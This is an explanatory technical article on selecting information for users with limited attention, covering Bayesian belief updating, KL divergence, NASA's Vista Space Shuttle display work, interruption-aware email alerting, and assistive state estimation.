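# Choosing what to tell a person whose attention is limited

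## The problem and the concepts it needs

A computer system that holds more facts about a situation than its user can take in has to choose which ones to tell them. This is a problem for statistics, human-factors research and artificial intelligence. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) works out one example in detail, a guide for a person with impaired sight. A smartphone camera films the room, software recognises the objects in the picture, and a speaker names them. The person has a mental map of the building and can work out from an object's name where they must be standing. Naming every object in view might overwhelm the listener, so the guide names one at a time and has to choose which one to name.

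A fact's value depends on what the listener already believes and how they will interpret it, so size and distance are poor criteria for choosing what to name. A wall may be large and near, but there are walls everywhere. Naming a shower narrows things down a lot, provided the listener knows where the shower is. The guide therefore needs a way to predict how each name would change the listener's beliefs and to measure whether the change is an improvement.

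### States, observations and beliefs

The *assistant* is the system that sees more and decides what to show or say. The *user* is the person who receives the information and makes the decisions. The *state* is how the world actually is at a given moment, in the respects that matter to the task. For the guide, that means the user's position and the direction they face. An *observation* is evidence about the state, such as a sensor reading, an image or the spoken words "there is a shower in front of you". Because the state is hidden, the assistant and the user each rely on a *belief*, which gives a probability for each possible state, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

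*Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising a belief after an observation. Multiply the old probability of each state by the probability of getting that observation in that state, then rescale so that the results again add up to 1:

new b(s) = P(o | s) × b(s) / Σ P(o | s′) × b(s′)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s, P(o | s) is the probability of observation o in that state, and the sum runs over all states. Suppose a user considers four locations, A, B, C and D, equally likely and is then told that a plant is visible. On the user's map, the plant is equally easy to see from A and B and invisible from C and D. The probabilities of C and D fall to zero, and those of A and B each rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

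The user also moves. The standard model of acting over a series of steps without seeing the state is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward that represents what the person is trying to achieve. At each step, the probabilities of where the user might be first shift to account for the action, and the new observation then reweights them. Earlier observations still help locate the user because these probabilities carry over from step to step. For example, suppose a user is unsure whether they are at A or B. If they walk forward and then hear of a door that lies beyond A but not beyond B, they can tell both where they are now and that they started at A.

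The guide does not know the user's reward. The user may want to reach the kitchen or the front door, so the guide cannot sensibly say "turn left". It can help the user know where they are, and Reddy and colleagues have it choose the observation that should bring the user's belief closest to the guide's.

The assistant has no access to the user's belief, so it relies on a *user model*, a prediction of how the user's belief or action will respond to an observation. A good user model may describe a poorly informed user. For example, hearing "a plant" won't change the belief of someone who never learned where the plants are, but a model that assumes they know the complete map will wrongly predict that it does.

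### Limits on what the user can take in

A *bandwidth limit* is a cap on how much the user can receive or process in a given time. For the guide, this limit is one object per step. *Cognitive load* is the demand that a task and its information place on the user's attention and memory. Each added fact increases this load even when the message is within the cap, so an assistant may do best to stay well below the cap.

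In decision theory, information that takes no time or effort to obtain and process can only improve a decision. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, first published in 1995, Horvitz and Barry (2013) reviewed psychological evidence on why people do need time and effort to process information. People process information mostly one item after another, more slowly as the quantity grows and faster when someone filters out what is irrelevant. A 1956 study estimated that a person can consider between five and nine separate "chunks" at once, and a later study found that people surrounded by distractions could retain and reason about no more than two concepts. What counts as a chunk depends on training. An experienced engineer may see six numbers as one pattern, while a novice reads them separately.

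Emergency workers describe similar trouble. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 first responders in eight countries. The respondents attributed fatigue and overload to fragmented information arriving at once, multitasking, and having to decide quickly on incomplete evidence. They also mentioned 24-hour shifts and the heat inside protective suits, which choosing messages differently would not relieve. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, so the answers are better evidence that these kinds of load exist than of how common each is.

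Human-factors researchers have a name for what the user should end up with: *situational awareness*. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, set out the theory and named attention and working memory as critical limits on it. Endsley's model has three levels:

- Perception: noticing the relevant elements of a situation.
- Comprehension: understanding what they mean for the task.
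- Projection: anticipating what they will do next.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to the report that one worker writes for the next. At the level of perception, the report states that a door is locked. Comprehension adds that the door blocks the way to the current goal, and projection adds that the successor will soon need a particular key. A report that lists every perceived fact without showing which ones matter leaves all of that interpretation to the reader. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) describes a test for the three levels in which researchers freeze a task, blank the display and question the operator.

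A belief, as defined above, covers only part of this. Its probabilities over locations represent where the user thinks they are, but not whether they understand why that location matters. Projection also requires the user to know what each action leads to.

### How far one belief is from another

The usual measure of the gap between two beliefs is the *KL divergence*, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. With p as the reference belief and q as the one under comparison, it is

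D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × log₂ [ p(s) / q(s) ]

States with p(s) = 0 contribute nothing to the sum. The result, in bits, is zero when the beliefs match and grows without limit as q approaches zero for a state that is likely under p. For an assistant choosing what to say, p is the assistant's belief and q is the belief that the user model predicts. If the assistant is certain of the state, the formula reduces to log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the user gives to the true state. The result is 1 bit if that probability is one half and 2 bits if it is one quarter.

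We can now work out the guide's choice. The guide has established from the camera that the user is at A, but the user still thinks A, B, C and D are equally likely. Three objects are in view.

| Object the guide names | User's belief in A, B, C, D afterwards | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Visible only from A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| Visible from A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 bit |
| In a place the user does not know | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits |

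The error before any remark is 2 bits. Naming the landmark unique to A removes all of it, while naming the object whose place the user does not know removes none. If the unfamiliar object is also visible only from A, an assistant whose user model wrongly assumes a complete mental map would rate that object as highly as the landmark. It might then name the object and leave the user as lost as before.

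The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that the user treats a named object as something that merely happens to be in view. A user who knew that the guide always picks the best landmark would instead conclude from "a plant" that they are not at A, because at A the guide would have mentioned something better.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the choice of reference matters. If the user's belief were the reference, naming the plant would give an infinite divergence, because the user still gives B a probability of 0.5 and the guide has ruled B out. The unfamiliar object would also give an infinite divergence, so a remark that halves the user's options would look no better than a useless one.

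### When a large change of belief is a mistake

It is tempting to skip the comparison with the assistant's belief and simply pick whatever the user would learn most from. The natural measure for that is *information gain*, the reduction in uncertainty that an observation brings. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define it through Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a belief is:

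H(b) = −Σ b(s) × log₂ b(s)

information gain = H(belief before) − H(belief after)

Four equally likely locations have an entropy of 2 bits. The three objects leave 0, 1 and 2 bits, so their gains are 2, 1 and 0 bits, equal to the amounts by which they reduce the user's error. The two measures agree here because each remark only rules out wrong locations, whereas evidence is often less clear-cut.

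A fuel tank may have a fault, and its operator starts with a probability of 0.5 that it does. A pressure sensor has raised an alarm, which is nine times as likely with a fault as without one. A second, much more accurate gauge reads normal, which is 81 times as likely without a fault as with one. The two instruments' errors are independent, so together the readings favour "no fault" by 81 to 9, and the assistant, which has both, believes the probability of a fault is 0.1. The assistant shows the operator only the alarm. This is a true report of what the sensor registered, but a Bayesian operator who sees nothing else raises the probability of a fault to 0.9.

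By any measure of how much the operator learned, the message looks worthwhile. The divergence of the new belief from the old one is 0.53 bits. Entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47, which is again a gain of 0.53 bits, and the figures would be the same had the operator moved to 0.1, the correct value. But the distance from the assistant's belief was 0.53 bits to begin with, and it is now 2.54:

before: 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.53

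after: 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) = 2.54

Saying nothing, or showing only the gauge reading, would have been much better. The gauge reading alone moves the operator's belief to about 0.01, which is overconfident but only 0.18 bits from the assistant's belief. Showing both readings makes the operator's belief match the assistant's, if the operator has time to read both.

### Measurements not yet made and facts already held

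Most of the mathematics of information gain comes from a different problem, the design of experiments. There nobody knows the result yet. The experimenter has to choose what to measure, and cannot maximise the information gain directly because it depends on an outcome that is still to come. Rainforth and colleagues therefore average over the outcomes that the current belief predicts, which gives the *expected information gain*:

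EIG = Σ P(y) × [ H(belief before) − H(belief after y) ]

where y runs over the possible results. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace the criterion to a paper by Dennis Lindley in 1956. It equals the expected KL divergence of the new belief from the old, and also the mutual information between the result and the unknown quantity.

The pressure sensor does well by this standard. Suppose it raises the alarm for nine in ten faulty tanks and one in ten of the others. An operator whose belief is at 0.5 will move to 0.9 if the alarm goes off and to 0.1 if it doesn't. Either change is a gain of 0.53 bits, so that is also the expected gain, and an engineer deciding whether to install the sensor should count it in the sensor's favour. The assistant already knows that the alarm has gone off and what the gauge reads, so it has no outcomes left to average over. Its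 task is to predict how each known fact would change the operator's belief and to compare the predicted belief with its own. Horvitz and Barry made the same distinction when they calculated decision value for Space Shuttle displays, between the value of a reading that a system has yet to obtain and the value of revealing one that it already holds.

The result also depends on whose belief goes into the formula. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates this with two tests for the same condition, whose expected gains vary with how probable the condition was beforehand. An assistant that starts from its own belief calculates what would be informative to itself. If a guide has already identified a landmark, mentioning it gives the guide no new information, but it may be what the user needs to hear.

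David Blackwell proved that more informative data never raise the expected loss of a decision maker who picks the best action for every belief they might reach. Despite appearances, the fuel-tank example is consistent with this theorem, which concerns an average over all the readings that could have arrived. Operators who see only the pressure sensor do benefit on average. They are harmed in the cases where the sensor is wrong, and the assistant, which has the second gauge, can tell that this is probably one of those cases.

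The condition about picking the best action is also easy to violate. Suppose an operator shuts an engine down whenever they put the chance of a fault above 0.2, even though a needless shutdown is exactly as bad as a missed fault, so the right threshold is 0.5. At a belief of 0.1, they leave the engine running and are wrong 10% of the time. A sound test then raises their belief to 0.3 in a third of cases and lowers it to 0 in the rest. At 0.3 they shut the engine down, which is wrong 70% of the time, so their overall error rate rises to 23%, whereas an operator using the right threshold would have stayed at 10%.

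*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) proves this in general, for data that someone else will act on by a fixed rule. The expected loss is the loss that would remain if that person took the best action, plus the extra loss from following the rule instead. If the action is to report probabilities, scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the extra loss is the expected KL divergence from the experimenter's belief to the reported one, which is the guide's error averaged over results.

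The mismatch can change what is worth measuring. In one of their simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods, divided into 16 zones, before a consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer suspects four of the zones and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good. An inspection plan trained to anticipate this consumer made 96% of its first five inspections in the suspect zones. A plan trained for the manufacturer's own judgement made 15% there and stopped once the manufacturer's decision was settled, and the consumer then accepted fewer than 1% of batches. The first plan's total loss was 36% lower than that of the best alternative. However, it was trained on the consumer's exact rule, which an assistant will rarely know for a real person.

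### Bits and decisions

Even if the user model is right and the user reasons well, the fact that carries the most bits can be the wrong one to pass on. Suppose the visually impaired user is walking down a corridor towards a staircase. A picture hangs on the wall, and to the user it is equally likely to be any of 16. One stair is broken, and the user gives that a probability of 0.1. The guide knows both facts. Naming the picture would remove log₂ 16 = 4 bits of error, and mentioning the stair would remove log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A guide that chooses by counting bits will name the picture, which has no bearing on how the user should walk. Horvitz and Barry's measure gives no value to a fact that leaves the user's action unchanged.

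The state by definition includes only what the task involves, so one could fairly object that the picture should never have been part of it. But somebody then has to decide in advance what the task involves. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) starts from the same difficulty in experimental design, where reducing uncertainty about a model's parameters may not improve decisions, because only some of the parameters affect the objective.

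Leaving out irrelevant facts does not fully solve the problem, though. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) constructs a case with two unknowns that are both part of the right answer. The first is equally likely to be true or false. The second is true with some probability below one half, say 0.1, and mistakes about it are far more harmful. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 1 on the first and 100 on the second. Finding out the first yields 1 bit and reduces the expected loss by 0.5. Finding out the second yields only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 10. Raising the ratio of the second loss to the first can make the choice with more bits arbitrarily poor.

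Tuisov also shows that information gain equals decision value exactly when the decision consists of stating probabilities and the penalty is the logarithmic score. For other decisions with a bounded loss, the expected reduction in loss is at most the worst possible loss times √(I/2), where I is the expected information gain in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, a measurement expected to yield 0.01 nats can reduce the loss by at most about 7% of the worst possible loss, on average. This is only an upper bound, so a measurement with a large I may not reduce the loss at all.

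The ceiling helps rule out measurements before anyone makes them, but it does not apply to facts the assistant already knows. Suppose an operator will shut down an engine if they think the probability of a fault is at least 0.5. They currently estimate it at 0.49, while the assistant knows for certain that there is a fault. A remark that raises the operator's estimate to 0.51 changes their belief by only about a thousandth of a bit, but it leads them to shut down the engine in time to save it.

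## Space Shuttle displays at Mission Control

Flight controllers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston faced such decisions whenever the Space Shuttle fired its engines. In 1991 NASA and the aerospace company Rockwell began the Vista project to control how much engine information the controllers' screens showed. The propulsion team watched two systems. The orbital maneuvering system (OMS) had two large engines, left and right, for major changes of orbit. The reaction control system (RCS) had three banks of smaller thrusters for fine movements and keeping the Shuttle steady.

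If something looked wrong while an OMS engine was firing, the controller could let the burn continue, stop it, or switch to a backup arrangement of engines and propellant. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle. If the burn stopped too early, the Shuttle could fall short of its target velocity and then have to ditch in the ocean or miss its chance to re-enter the atmosphere.

The main screen showed figures for both engines and all three banks of thrusters together, in a fixed layout. To see whether a pressure had been rising or falling, controllers had to call up another screen with a large table of numbers. New team members found this hardest in a crisis.

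*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, 1993) describes the project's first prototype, VPROP. Its successor, Vista-II, read live data from the Shuttle. Horvitz and Barry say Vista-II entered service in 1993, but *Vista Goes Online* (Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, 1994) describes it as still being certified.

### Failed engines and failed sensors

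A low pressure reading may mean that a tank is losing pressure or that the sensor is broken. To tell these apart, the Vista team built a *Bayesian network* for the OMS engine, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows between nodes that influence each other. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. In VPROP's network, the true pressure in the helium tank influenced the readings of two separate sensors, and each reading also depended on whether that sensor had an error. A sensor error is plausible if one sensor reads low and the other reads normal, but a real loss of pressure is much more likely if both read low.

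Experienced controllers also knew how sensors tend to fail. A broken sensor may produce a regular wave, or drift upwards when the quantity it measures can physically only fall. The team built this knowledge into the networks. The networks were most useful when an earlier failure had disabled many of the main sensors, because they could still combine readings from the secondary sensors with the known rate of each fault.

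Vista-II used one copy of the network for each engine. It sorted every reading into a category such as low, nominal or high, and recalculated the fault probabilities whenever a category changed. It then scored four actions: continue, stop, and two backup configurations, one for an engine failure and one for a propellant failure. To score an action, it multiplied the action's utility under each possible fault by the probability of that fault, then added the results. The team took the utilities and the initial fault probabilities from a survey of all the flight controllers who monitored OMS burns. Controllers could also tell the program whether a burn was critical and what backups remained, which changed the utilities.

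### Panels that expand and shrink

VPROP gave each engine and each bank of thrusters its own panel. A panel could grow to show more detail or shrink to a brief summary, but the panels kept their relative positions so that controllers always knew where to look. During an OMS burn, the two engine panels were large and the three thruster panels were small. An expert had decided in advance what each size of panel should contain.

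When the probability that the left engine was normal fell below a threshold, its panel expanded and its button turned red. Two lists of possible faults then appeared, one ranked by probability and the other by probability multiplied by the harm a delay would cause. For example, a fault with probability 0.1 and harm 50 would rank below a fault with probability 0.6 and harm 5 on the first list, but above it on the second. Clicking on a fault brought up graphs of the relevant trends.

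Vista-II similarly showed a summary of the fault groups by default, and it switched to the full list when the probability of any fault passed a threshold that the controller could set with a slider. A second slider set the probability at which the program stopped updating its diagnosis. Barry and colleagues included this because some faults first produce a clear pattern of readings and later look like a different fault. However, once the program stops updating, later evidence cannot correct a wrong diagnosis.

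In both systems, controllers could override the automatic choices and open any display from a menu. The override mattered because the rules for enlarging a panel were crude. They depended on how likely a fault was, but a controller who is already sure of the fault and the remedy gains nothing from extra detail.

### The value of revealing a reading

For the next version, Horvitz and Barry worked out how much an extra reading would improve the controller's decision. They called this the *expected value of revealed information* (EVRI). They assumed that the controller reasons exactly as the expert network does, but only from the readings on display.

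Let E be the readings already on the screen, e an extra reading, and "all" everything the assistant holds. The utility of action a in state s is u(a, s). The calculation first finds the action that looks best to someone who sees only E:

a*(E) = the action a with the highest Σ u(a, s) × P(s | E)

It then scores this action using the assistant's own belief, which rests on all the evidence:

V(E) = Σ u(a*(E), s) × P(s | all)

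EVRI is the difference that the extra reading makes to the score:

EVRI = V(E + e) − V(E)

Suppose that a reading during a burn is abnormal, and the cause is either an engine fault or a sensor fault. These are invented utilities for two of the possible actions:

| Action | Engine fault | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 |
| Stop | 80 | 60 |

From the core display alone, an operator would put the probability of an engine fault at 0.7. Continuing would then be worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 and stopping 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74, so they would stop. The assistant also has a trend reading that points to a broken sensor, and from all the evidence it calculates the probability of an engine fault as 0.1. At that probability, continuing is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and stopping 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62. If the assistant reveals the trend, the operator's probability also falls to 0.1 and they continue.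 The EVRI is therefore 90 − 62 = 28.

With these utilities, the operator switches from stopping to continuing when the probability of an engine fault drops below one third. A reading that lowered it only to 0.35 would therefore have an EVRI of zero, however many bits of error it removed. A reading that lowered it to 0.01 would have an EVRI of 28, the same as one that lowered it to the correct 0.1. Calculating EVRI requires utilities, which the Vista team could get from the flight controllers but the guide for the visually impaired user lacked.

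EVRI is negative for a misleading reading like the fuel-tank alarm. A reading that raised the operator's probability from 0.1 to 0.7 would have an EVRI of −28. But no selection of readings can score higher than the complete set, which by definition leads to the highest-scoring action, so the only reason to hide a reading from an ideal operator is the time it takes to read.

### Subtracting the time it takes to read

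The *net expected value of revealed information* (NEVRI) includes this time. The utility becomes u(a, s, t), where t is the delay before the operator acts, and t(E) is the time needed to read the display E. Both the operator's choice and its score now use this delay:

NEVRI = V(E + e, with delay t(E + e)) − V(E, with delay t(E))

Suppose the trend takes 5 seconds to read. If each second of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 2, the net value of showing the trend is 28 − 10 = 18, and the display should include it. If each second reduces the value by 6, the net value is 28 − 30 = −2, and the operator does slightly better without the trend, even though they will then stop a burn that should probably continue. The net value is zero when each second of delay reduces the value by 5.6.

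This simple subtraction works because delay in the example causes the same loss whatever the fault and the action. In a real burn, delay may be harmless if a sensor has failed and very dangerous if the engine has. The full formula allows for this by weighting the loss under each fault by its probability. If delay causes a loss of 20 per second under an engine fault and none under a sensor fault, and the probability of an engine fault is 0.1, the expected loss is 2 per second. A long enough delay can also change which action is best.

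Reading times are hard to know in advance. Horvitz and Barry treated reading time as a fixed function of how much is on the screen, but noted that the formula could use a range of possible times instead. They hoped future psychological research would supply the actual figures, including how much clutter slows people down and how much a changing layout confuses them.

### Replacing the expert with the actual operator

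A trainee may see the same trend and fail to realise that it means a broken sensor. The *expected value of displayed information* (EVDI) therefore replaces the ideal choice a*(E) with P(a | E), the probability that this particular operator takes action a after seeing E. The assistant still scores each action with its own belief:

U(a, t) = Σ u(a, s, t) × P(s | all)

EVDI = Σ P(a | E + e) × U(a, t(E + e)) − Σ P(a | E) × U(a, t(E))

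The first formula sums over states and the second over actions. In the engine example, continuing is worth 28 more than stopping, so the EVDI is 28 times the rise in the probability that the operator continues, minus the loss from time spent reading. If each second subtracts 2, a trend that raises a trainee's probability of continuing from 0.1 to 0.6 is worth 14 − 10 = 4. If the trainee cannot interpret the trend at all, it is worth −10, because they lose five seconds and then do what they would have done anyway. The same reading was worth 18 for the expert.

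The equation covers one decision at a time, so it does not account for an operator who starts ignoring the display after it has misled them.

### How trainers built models of trainees

To calculate EVDI, the assistant needs P(a | E) for every display it might show. Horvitz and Barry first considered asking experienced trainers to estimate directly what trainees would do, but this was difficult because the trainers would have had to analyse many situations.

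Modeling what trainees believed about the engine was easier. The trainers started from the expert network, removed the distinctions and connections they thought trainees did not know about, and revised the remaining probabilities. For example, a trainer might remove the node for an error in a helium pressure sensor. The resulting network would treat a drifting reading as a real change in pressure, as a trainee might. Trainers could make different networks for different levels of experience. Horvitz and Barry report that the trainers were comfortable with this work and that the models performed like users at some level of training in tests, but they give no figures for how closely the predictions matched.

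Removing parts of a network is a good way to represent what a trainee has not learned. It is less suited to false beliefs, such as an imagined connection between two readings, because the trainer would have to add these to the network.

The pruned network predicts only beliefs, so Horvitz and Barry needed a further step to predict actions. They asked experts how the preferences of new and seasoned operators differed, and then tried two approaches. The first assumed that operators choose the action with the highest expected utility according to their own beliefs and preferences. The second, more cautious approach assumed only that operators are more likely to choose an action the higher its expected utility. If a trainee finds continuing and stopping almost equally attractive, the first approach predicts a definite choice, while the second gives the two actions nearly equal probabilities.

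EVDI takes much more work than EVRI, which concerned Horvitz and Barry. They hoped that programs could eventually learn user models from data. They preferred EVRI for live missions, where only experts made real-time decisions and it was reasonable to assume expert reasoning. They thought EVDI was more promising for training.

Both measures also treat the expert network's probabilities as correct. If the network omits a type of fault, a reading that would alert an experienced controller to that fault may have an EVRI of zero, and a display that relied on EVRI would not show it. Horvitz and Barry wanted later versions to estimate how reliable their diagnoses were and to detect when a human was likely to know better. Until then, the controllers' ability to open any display by hand was an important safeguard.

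### Too many combinations to search

In principle, the assistant should compare every possible selection of readings and show the one with the highest net value. With 20 readings there are about a million selections, and with 30 there are more than a billion. For each selection, the assistant has to work out what the operator would probably believe, during a burn in which seconds matter.

Horvitz and Barry suggested several shortcuts. The assistant can choose between a few ready-made groups of readings, such as the different sizes of a panel, or start from a core display and add a group only if it would improve the decision. It can also consider readings one at a time, or look only a few steps ahead. Designers can also do the calculations in advance and use the results to improve a fixed layout.

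An assistant that considers readings one at a time can miss valuable combinations. Suppose the evidence for a sensor fault in the engine example comes from three independent, equally strong readings instead of a single trend. Any one of them lowers the operator's probability of an engine fault from 0.7 to 0.46, which is not enough to change the decision, so each has an EVRI of zero. Any two lower it to 0.23 and are worth 28 together, but an assistant that checks only single readings will reveal none of the three.

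Horvitz and Barry also proposed keeping all the data on the screen and using colour to highlight the most valuable items. To value an item, the program calculates the effect of hiding it while everything else stays visible. Highlighting is safer than removing data, but redundant evidence causes a problem here too. With all three readings on display, hiding any one leaves the operator at 0.23 and the decision unchanged. The program would therefore give each reading a value of zero and highlight none, although together they are the reason to continue the burn. Valuing them as a group would avoid this.

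### What NASA used and how well it worked

The value measures were newer than the system in the control room. By the time of the 1995 paper, the different parts of the project had reached different stages:

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Fault probabilities, ranked actions and panels that expand at a threshold | In service in Vista-II |
| EVRI to highlight critical readings in colour | Working in a prototype of Vista-III |
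| EVRI to add extra data and resize panels | Under investigation |
| EVDI with models of trainees | User models built; proposed for training |

Horvitz and Barry expected Vista-III to receive certification within a year.

The evidence that any of this helped controllers is thin. NASA's propulsion team reviewed VPROP enthusiastically, and Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees reacted the same way to the later system. Barry and colleagues write that the probabilities and utilities "worked extremely well during rigorous tests", but they give no results. None of these accounts compares controllers' speed or accuracy with the old and new displays. Vista-II also recommended actions, so such a comparison would have needed to separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of managing the screen. A controller who simply follows the recommendations will act the same way whichever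 readings are visible.

### From engine burns to email

Horvitz moved the idea to office computers, where the main cost of a message is the interruption. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, first published in 1999, considered when a computer should alert someone to a new email. The user will probably check their inbox eventually, so an alert is useful only because they see the message sooner:

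value of an immediate alert = cost per minute of delay × expected minutes until the user would have looked

net value = value of the alert − expected cost of the interruption

Suppose a message loses 0.5 in value per minute and the user will probably check it in 20 minutes, so an immediate alert is worth 10. If an interruption does 2 units of harm while the user is browsing and 20 during a meeting, and the two are equally likely, the expected harm is 11. This exceeds the alert's value, so the computer should stay silent. If the probability of a meeting is only 0.2, the expected harm falls to 5.6 and the alert has a net value of 4.4. Announcing several messages together can be better still, because their values add up and the user is interrupted only once, though for longer.

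This method avoids most of the modelling that EVDI required. A program called Priorities estimated how urgent each message was from features such as the sender and phrases like "as soon as possible", instead of predicting what the user would do with it. One researcher rated 200 of their own messages, and the program's estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with these ratings. This is a good match to one person's sense of urgency, but it does not show whether the alerts were useful.

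A later system, the Notification Platform, applied the same reasoning to several devices. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes how it compared ways of delivering each message, such as a small silent notice or a large one with a sound. It calculated the net value of each option in dollars, taking into account how much of the message would fit and how likely the user was to notice it.

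The dollar costs came from asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption. In Horvitz and Apacible's *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), two people watched five hours of video of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. Models trained on each person's computer activity, calendar, sound and video predicted the right level 73% and 64% of the time, respectively. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. The models' results are probably optimistic because the researchers divided the recordings into two-second pieces and randomly assigned them to training or testing, so many test pieces would have come from moments right next to training pieces.

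The models also transferred poorly between people. When the researchers used each person's model to predict the other's answers, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people, including these two, reached 55% and 66%. An assistant therefore seems to need at least some data from each new user. For *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible collected such data by asking users at intervals, in a pop-up window, whether they were busy. After several weeks, the personal models for four colleagues were right between 70% and 87% of the time, but the participants found the questions somewhat annoying.

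A simpler option is to hold a message until the user is free, with a limit on how long it can wait. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) works out when waiting is worthwhile. If a busy user has a constant chance λ of becoming free each second, and an interruption costs c, the computer should keep waiting as long as the message loses value at a steady rate below λ × c per second. In records from 113 Microsoft employees, busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average. If these periods end at a constant rate, λ is about 0.023, so it is worth waiting to avoid a one-dollar interruption if the delay costs less than about 2.3 cents per second. The employees had defined "busy" by which program was active and whether a conversation was under way, so some of the short periods may have ended when an employee switched windows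 but was still concentrating.

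## Assistive state estimation

Horvitz and Barry's value calculations needed a utility for every combination of fault and action, and trainers who could describe how a novice thinks. Few assistants outside a control room will have either. *Assistive state estimation* (ASE), the method Reddy and colleagues used in the guide for the visually impaired user, needs neither. The assistant uses a record of the user's actions to learn how they form beliefs.

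### One step of the algorithm

At every step, the assistant:

1. receives the true observation, such as the list of all objects in view of a camera, and updates its own belief
2. uses the user model to predict what the user would believe after each observation it could pass on
3. calculates the KL divergence between its own belief and each prediction, and passes on the observation with the lowest
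4. waits for the user to act, then starts again from the new state.

In step 3, the assistant chooses the observation x that minimises

D( b(s | o₁, …, oₜ) ‖ b̂(s | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x) )

Here b is the assistant's belief and b̂ is the user model's prediction of the user's belief. The o's are the observations the assistant has received, and the x's are the ones it has passed on to the user. Both beliefs also depend on the user's past actions, which the formula above omits for brevity. After five steps, the user may have heard about five objects while the assistant has seen fifty. The choice of x affects only b̂, so b is a fixed target.

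The formula does not require x to be a true observation. Reddy and colleagues also used it to alter the picture in a driving game and a lunar landing game, but in the experiments described here the assistant only chooses among true facts.

With a few hundred possible states, the assistant can calculate its own belief and the user's exactly, but this is impractical when the state is something like an image. In that case, a neural network condenses the observations so far into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the belief becomes a bell curve of fixed width around that point. The KL divergence between two such curves is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, so the assistant picks the observation that should move the user's point closest to its own. Because the width is fixed, the model cannot represent a user whose best guess is right but who is very unsure of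 it.

### Choosing without knowing the goal

If the user's belief matched the assistant's exactly and the user planned well, they would act as well as the assistant's information allows, whether they were heading for the kitchen or the front door. The assistant therefore doesn't need to know the user's goal when it chooses which observation to give them.

The argument is weaker when one remark can correct only part of the user's error. Suppose the user is at A and considers A, B, C and D equally likely. One available remark would leave A and B as possibilities, and another would leave A and C. Both leave an error of 1 bit, so ASE scores them equally. But if the kitchen is to the left from A and B and to the right from C, a user who wants the kitchen will know which way to turn after the first remark but not after the second. The second remark may be more useful to a user who wants the front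 door. An assistant could use the user's goal to break the tie, but if it mistook the goal, it could choose the worse remark.

### What a one-step choice gives up

ASE is *greedy*: it minimises the error at the end of the current step and does not consider what it could say next. Suppose a user is standing still at A and considers eight locations, A to H, equally likely. The assistant can mention three objects:

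- a plant, visible from A, B and C
- a clock, visible from A, B, D and E
- a lamp, visible from A, C, F and G.

The plant leaves the fewest possible locations, so ASE mentions it first. Mentioning the clock next would leave A and B, and mentioning the lamp instead would leave A and C, so the user is still unsure after two remarks either way. If the assistant had mentioned the clock and then the lamp, only A would have remained.

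| Order of remarks | Error after one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, clock, lamp (ASE) | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Clock, lamp, plant | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The loss here is modest. Assistive state estimation (ASE) makes progress at every step because it gives credit for every location that a remark rules out, whereas the one-at-a-time search for valuable engine readings could end up showing nothing.

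Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, as it did for the Shuttle displays. Planning just two remarks with 78 objects means considering 6,006 ordered pairs, and for each pair the assistant would have to predict where the user walks between the two remarks.

The objective also has no term for the effort of listening. The user model can limit the user to one object per step, but within that limit, a remark that removes a hundredth of a bit always scores better than saying nothing.

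### Learning how the user forms beliefs

The designer specifies a family of possible user models, each identified by a parameter θ. θ could be a single number, a table of how strongly each object influences the user, or all the weights of a neural network. The assistant then searches the family for the model that best explains what the user did.

For this it needs *demonstrations*, recordings of what the user observed and did while attempting a task. After each attempt, the assistant asks what the user was trying to do. It can then calculate a near-optimal *policy* for that goal, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The user did not know the state, so the model averages the policy over what they might have believed:

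P(a | history, θ) = Σ π(a | s) × b_θ(s | history)

The assistant estimates θ by *maximum likelihood*. It picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log P(a | history, θ) over all actions in the demonstrations. The assistant needs to know the goals of these demonstrations, but it can then use the model to help with goals it doesn't know.

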